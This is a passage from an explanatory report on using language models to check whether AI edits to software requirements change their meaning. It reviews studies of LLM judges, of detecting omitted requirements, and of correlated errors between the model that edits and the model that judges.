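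The single prompt performed best by a wide margin. Ahir suggests that systems with several steps carry early mistakes into later steps, and that breaking a sentence into fields can discard useful context. The comparison is incomplete, though. About 200 samples for the method in the fourth row ran without the language model because of request limits. IDRAAK's most elaborate version, which divides the work among eight specialised agents, also has a reported score of 0.474 on this test, but that score comes from a run without a language model.

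The single prompt's two scores imply about 26 wrong verdicts. Between 19 and 25 must have been false alarms, and at most seven were missed changes. So the prompt caught at least 99% of the planted changes and flagged roughly 13% to 18% of the harmless paraphrases. In the earlier hypothetical batch of 1,000 edits with 80 errors, a check with these rates would flag between 200 and 245 edits for human review and miss at most one error. Its MCC would fall to about 0.55 because most of the flagged edits would be sound. A team therefore cannot compare MCC values from batches with different error rates.

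A real batch would probably be harder to check. The test covered only 11 of IDRAAK's 15 kinds of drift, leaving out changed relations, changed references, lost exceptions and additions. The results therefore don't directly show whether the prompt would detect a missing "unless manual mode is active" or an invented 500-millisecond filter. Most of the planted changes were also simple, with 368 of the 748 involving negation or obligation. The prompt's six examples illustrated several of the kinds of change that the program planted.

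On PAWS-X, a collection of general sentence pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning, the single prompt's MCC was only 0.451, and adding the field differences raised it slightly, to 0.459. Comparing fields filled in by text patterns failed almost completely on these pairs, because ordinary sentences rarely contain units or words like "shall". This fast comparison is therefore useful for requirements in particular. It detected 95% of reversed statements and 92% of changes in obligation, but only 65% of omissions and 55% of substituted components or other named things.

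Teams might also want people to review only the edits the model is unsure about. On another set of general sentences, the model's stated confidence with the single prompt differed from its accuracy by 45 percentage points on average. Ahir reduced this gap to about one point by adjusting the confidence scores using examples with known answers. A team would need examples of its own edits with known answers before it could use a model's confidence to decide which edits people review.

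### Language models as judges

IDRAAK's single prompt uses a language model as a judge, a method that researchers have applied widely elsewhere but rarely to requirements. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025) lists only a few studies of requirements or specifications. One had Llama 2 assess requirements against the nine characteristics in standard 29148, which tests the quality of one text rather than whether two texts mean the same thing.

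In November 2026, Kaliutau tested how much a judge's verdict on one change depends on the text around it. Kaliutau took 80 passages of explanatory prose, many on scientific topics, and planted one change in each, such as "some streams" becoming "all streams" or "roughly 1.5 percent" becoming "exactly 1.5 percent". One version of each passage contained only that change. In another, the model Gemma 4 31B also reworded all the other sentences but kept the altered sentence word for word. Both versions should fail a check for preserved meaning.

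Four models judged each version. They then judged the reworded passages again, using a short checklist that required them to examine every claim, qualification, negation, frequency and causal statement, and to reject any addition, omission or change in certainty. The table shows how often each model wrongly approved a passage.

| Judge | Planted change only | Surrounding text reworded too | Reworded text, with checklist |
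|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 (45%) | 61 of 77 (79%) | 19 of 80 (24%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 (16%) | 60 of 77 (78%) | 1 of 78 (1%) |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 (1%) | 27 of 78 (35%) | 0 of 78 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 (23%) | 0 of 77 |

On topics with usable verdicts for both versions, rewording raised false approvals by 23 to 60 percentage points, depending on the judge. The checklist lowered them by 24 to 76 points. No judge's verdict changed in the opposite direction on any of these topics.

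The judges sometimes identified a change and approved it anyway. In one passage, "often" became "always". DeepSeek rejected the version with only that change but approved a version that was also reworded, calling the difference "minor". It rejected the same reworded text when given the checklist. The checklist may work partly by setting a stricter standard, since without it "preserves the meaning" can reasonably refer to the general message.

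Kaliutau did not measure how often the checklist makes judges reject good paraphrases. The only acceptable versions in the test were originals with an added heading, and GLM rejected 8 of 77 of these with the checklist, compared with 4 of 78 without it. A review of 24 reworded passages found a possible second change of meaning in 20 of them, although Gemma's instructions were to keep every claim. Some of the correct rejections may have been for that second change.

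The percentages shouldn't be applied to requirements, but the pattern probably holds for them too. Changing "some" to "all" or "may" to "will" in an essay resembles changing which valves a requirement covers or turning "should" into "shall". A model that restructures a specification also changes a lot of text at once, which is when these judges did worst. A team can reduce the problem by giving the judge one requirement at a time, in its original and edited versions, with a checklist that lists conditions, exceptions, numbers, deadlines and binding verbs. Real edits could still be harder to judge than Kaliutau's, because an editing model normally also rewrites the sentence that contains the error.

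A judge who has just read the original may also expect the edited version to agree with it. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, tried to prevent this when checking whether formal specifications match requirements written in English. One model, which isn't shown the requirement, describes the formal text in plain English. A second model then compares that description with the requirement without seeing the formal text. In one example, a program was supposed to remove the first item in a list, but its specification described removing the last. The first model described the specification correctly, and the second detected the mismatch.

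Amster and colleagues tested automated checks on 3,234 pairs in four formal languages. They included harmless rewrites of the formal text so that a judge could not score well just by noticing an edit. They averaged the share of faithful pairs that the judge approved and the share of faulty pairs that it caught. This average ranged from 80% to 84% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 received both texts in a single prompt, and from 88% to 93% with the two-step method.

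Telling the judge which rewrites are harmless and which kinds of mismatch to look for accounted alone for 3 to 5 points of this gain. The rest came mostly from fewer false alarms. In one language, Lean, the share of faulty pairs caught fell from 96% to 88%. When the judge also saw the formal text, the benefit disappeared with the strongest judge tested. For two English requirements, one model could list the situations in which the edited sentence requires the valve to close, and another could compare that list with the original. Amster and colleagues did not test this use, and it should be tried on known errors first because of the drop in Lean.

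An automated judge also needs the change request, if there was one. If the customer raises the pressure limit to 75 kPa, an edit that makes this change correctly will fail any check for identical meaning. Trinkūnas and Miliauskaitė (2025), in *Fuzzy-Based Assessment of Stakeholder Feedback in Software Requirements*, give the judge the request and both versions and ask for two scores, one for making the requested change and one for preserving everything else. In 20 test cases, AI edits scored 19.3 out of 20 for preservation and people's edits scored 17.9. The judge was a small model, Qwen3-4B, so this is weak evidence that AI edits are more faithful. But the two scores would distinguish an edit that only changes the limit from one that also loses the manual-mode exception.

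### Finding what an edit removed

Kassab and AbdElhameed (2025), in *Detecting and Repairing Incomplete Software Requirements with Multi-LLM Ensembles*, tested whether models can detect missing requirements without seeing the original specification. They removed important requirements from four specifications, including one for methane monitoring and one for an Antarctic research station, and gave the incomplete versions to DeepSeek Chat, GPT-4o Mini and Claude Sonnet 4. They then counted how many of the removed requirements the models suggested adding.

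According to the study's summary, single models recovered 0% to 52% of the missing content, and the three models together recovered more than 75%. In the detailed results, single models averaged between 19% and 52.5%, but results for individual documents varied more widely. GPT-4o Mini and Claude each found everything missing from the methane document, while the worst result on another document was zero.

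How Kassab and AbdElhameed combined the models mattered as much as how many they used. When one model reconciled all three sets of suggestions, the group recovered 75% or 81%, depending on which model did it. A majority vote recovered 61% and a weighted vote 45%, less than Claude alone. Voting discards requirements that only one model suggested, and finding those is the main reason to use several models. Claude and GPT-4o Mini with reconciliation recovered 79%, so the third model added little.

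These models had to predict from general knowledge what such a specification should contain. Most methane monitors need an alarm, so a missing alarm is easy to predict. It is harder to predict that one customer wants the outflow valve left alone in manual mode. The method also produces suggestions that were never in the original. The researchers considered more than 95% of these plausible, but a team would still have to ask the customer about each one.

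Models can miss an omission even when they are given the original to compare with the edited version. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and changes to computer code, then asked 14 models to list the missing lines. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average F1 score, 71%. When asked to find inserted lines instead, three of the models scored at least 86% on the code and about 99.5% on the poems.

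Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in attention, the mechanism a model uses to relate one part of a text to another, because it can attend to an inserted line but not to a gap. Scores rose by 36% on average when the researchers marked each gap with a placeholder, which supports this explanation. The models tested are now old, and a file-comparison program would find every missing line in this test because the remaining lines were unchanged. It would be much less useful after a model has reworded the whole document.

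In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) created pairs of medical consultation notes that differed by one error and asked LLM judges to score each note against a transcript of the consultation. Across eight designs, the judges gave the faulty note a lower score in 79% to 94% of cases when the error was an added or altered fact, counting ties as half. For omissions, the figure was 50% to 63%, and chance would give 50%. Telling the judges to look for missing information, asking them eight times and optimizing the wording of the prompt did not produce a usable detector.

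Replacing "is anything missing?" with many smaller questions helped. The system first listed the facts in the transcript, then checked whether each was in the note.

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight ordinary judges | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| A separate check for each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| The same procedure in one long prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

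The best method missed almost two thirds of the omissions. Omissions should be easier to detect in requirements, because a specification already consists of separate statements, usually with numbers, whereas a model has to extract medical facts from a conversation. Fox and colleagues also limited how much most of the judges could reason before answering.

The same approach works for an edited specification if a program matches each original requirement to its place in the new version. Two versions with 3,000 requirements each have nine million possible pairs, far too many for a language model to read. Embeddings can quickly find the few sentences in the new version that are closest in topic to each original requirement. Embeddings represent negation poorly, but this does little harm at this stage and may even help, because a requirement that has gained a "not" should still be matched with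 its original.

The program can then check the matched sentences with a judge, a comparison of fields or a logic solver. In Hall and Eiers's test, a logic solver caught 63 of 64 planted faults. An original requirement with no match may have been omitted, and a new requirement with no match may be invented. If the edit has split a requirement, the program must compare the original with all its parts together, because each part alone will seem to have lost something.

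This method can fail when a document repeats information. Fox and colleagues found that neither of their better methods could reliably detect a missing fact if the note stated it again elsewhere. Suppose a model deletes the cabin-pressure requirement, but a table of alarm limits still mentions 70 kPa. A program might match the deleted requirement to the table and report nothing missing. Checking whether the matched text still requires the controller to close the valve would expose the error.

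Splitting the original into smaller statements can also lose information. In *ReqGenX*, Ayon, Fahmi and colleagues (2026) used language models to divide seven specifications from the PURE collection into single claims, each linked to its source. The claims were mostly faithful, but the share of the source they covered varied from 35.6% to 93.5%. Ayon and colleagues attribute many of the losses to differences in how finely the models divided the text. Still, if a claim is left off the list at this stage, a later check cannot report it missing. A team should therefore base the list on the original's numbered requirements where it can, and use a model only to break down each one.

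### Whether the editor and the judge share blind spots

If the same model edits a requirement and then judges the edit, it may misread the sentence the same way both times. Suppose 80 of 1,000 edits are wrong and the judge normally misses 10% of errors. It would approve 8 of the wrong edits. But if 30 of the 80 came from a misreading that the judge repeats, it would approve all 30 plus 10% of the other 50, for a total of 35.

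*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns of this problem for models in the same family, which often have similar training data and gaps in knowledge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence. It measured how often two models that both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly chose the same wrong answer. The rate was 60% across 71 models on one set of questions, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random, and 42% across 349 models on another set, compared with 13% at random.

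A shared developer explained only a small part of this agreement, raising it by about 2 percentage points in the first set and 7 in the second, where a shared architecture added another 8. More accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when they came from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the judge overrated models weaker than itself, particularly those from its own developer. Choosing a judge from another company is therefore a sensible precaution, but it gives much less independence than a team might expect.

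Studies of whether AI judges prefer text from their own model family have mixed results. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites an earlier study that found this preference even after adjusting for text quality. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points compared with other judges, while a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no detectable preference in any of three families. These studies measure preference more than missed errors, and a judge with no preference for its own family's style could still overlook the errors that family typically makes.

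Kaliutau's audit provides a small test closer to editing, because Gemma both reworded the passages and judged them. Gemma approved the most faulty passages, but this seems to reflect general leniency rather than a blind spot shared by rewriter and judge. It also approved 45% of the passages that contained only the planted change, which it had not reworded. Rewording raised its false approvals by 35 points, about the same as Qwen's 34 and well below DeepSeek's 60.

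None of these studies measured how often a model that edits requirements and a model that checks them make the same errors. A team could measure this by having several models judge the same known errors and counting how many the editor's own model misses but the others catch. Using a different kind of check alongside the judge should also help. A script that compares numbers and binding verbs also misses some errors, but it cannot misread "within 2 seconds" as a language model might, because it doesn't interpret the sentence.
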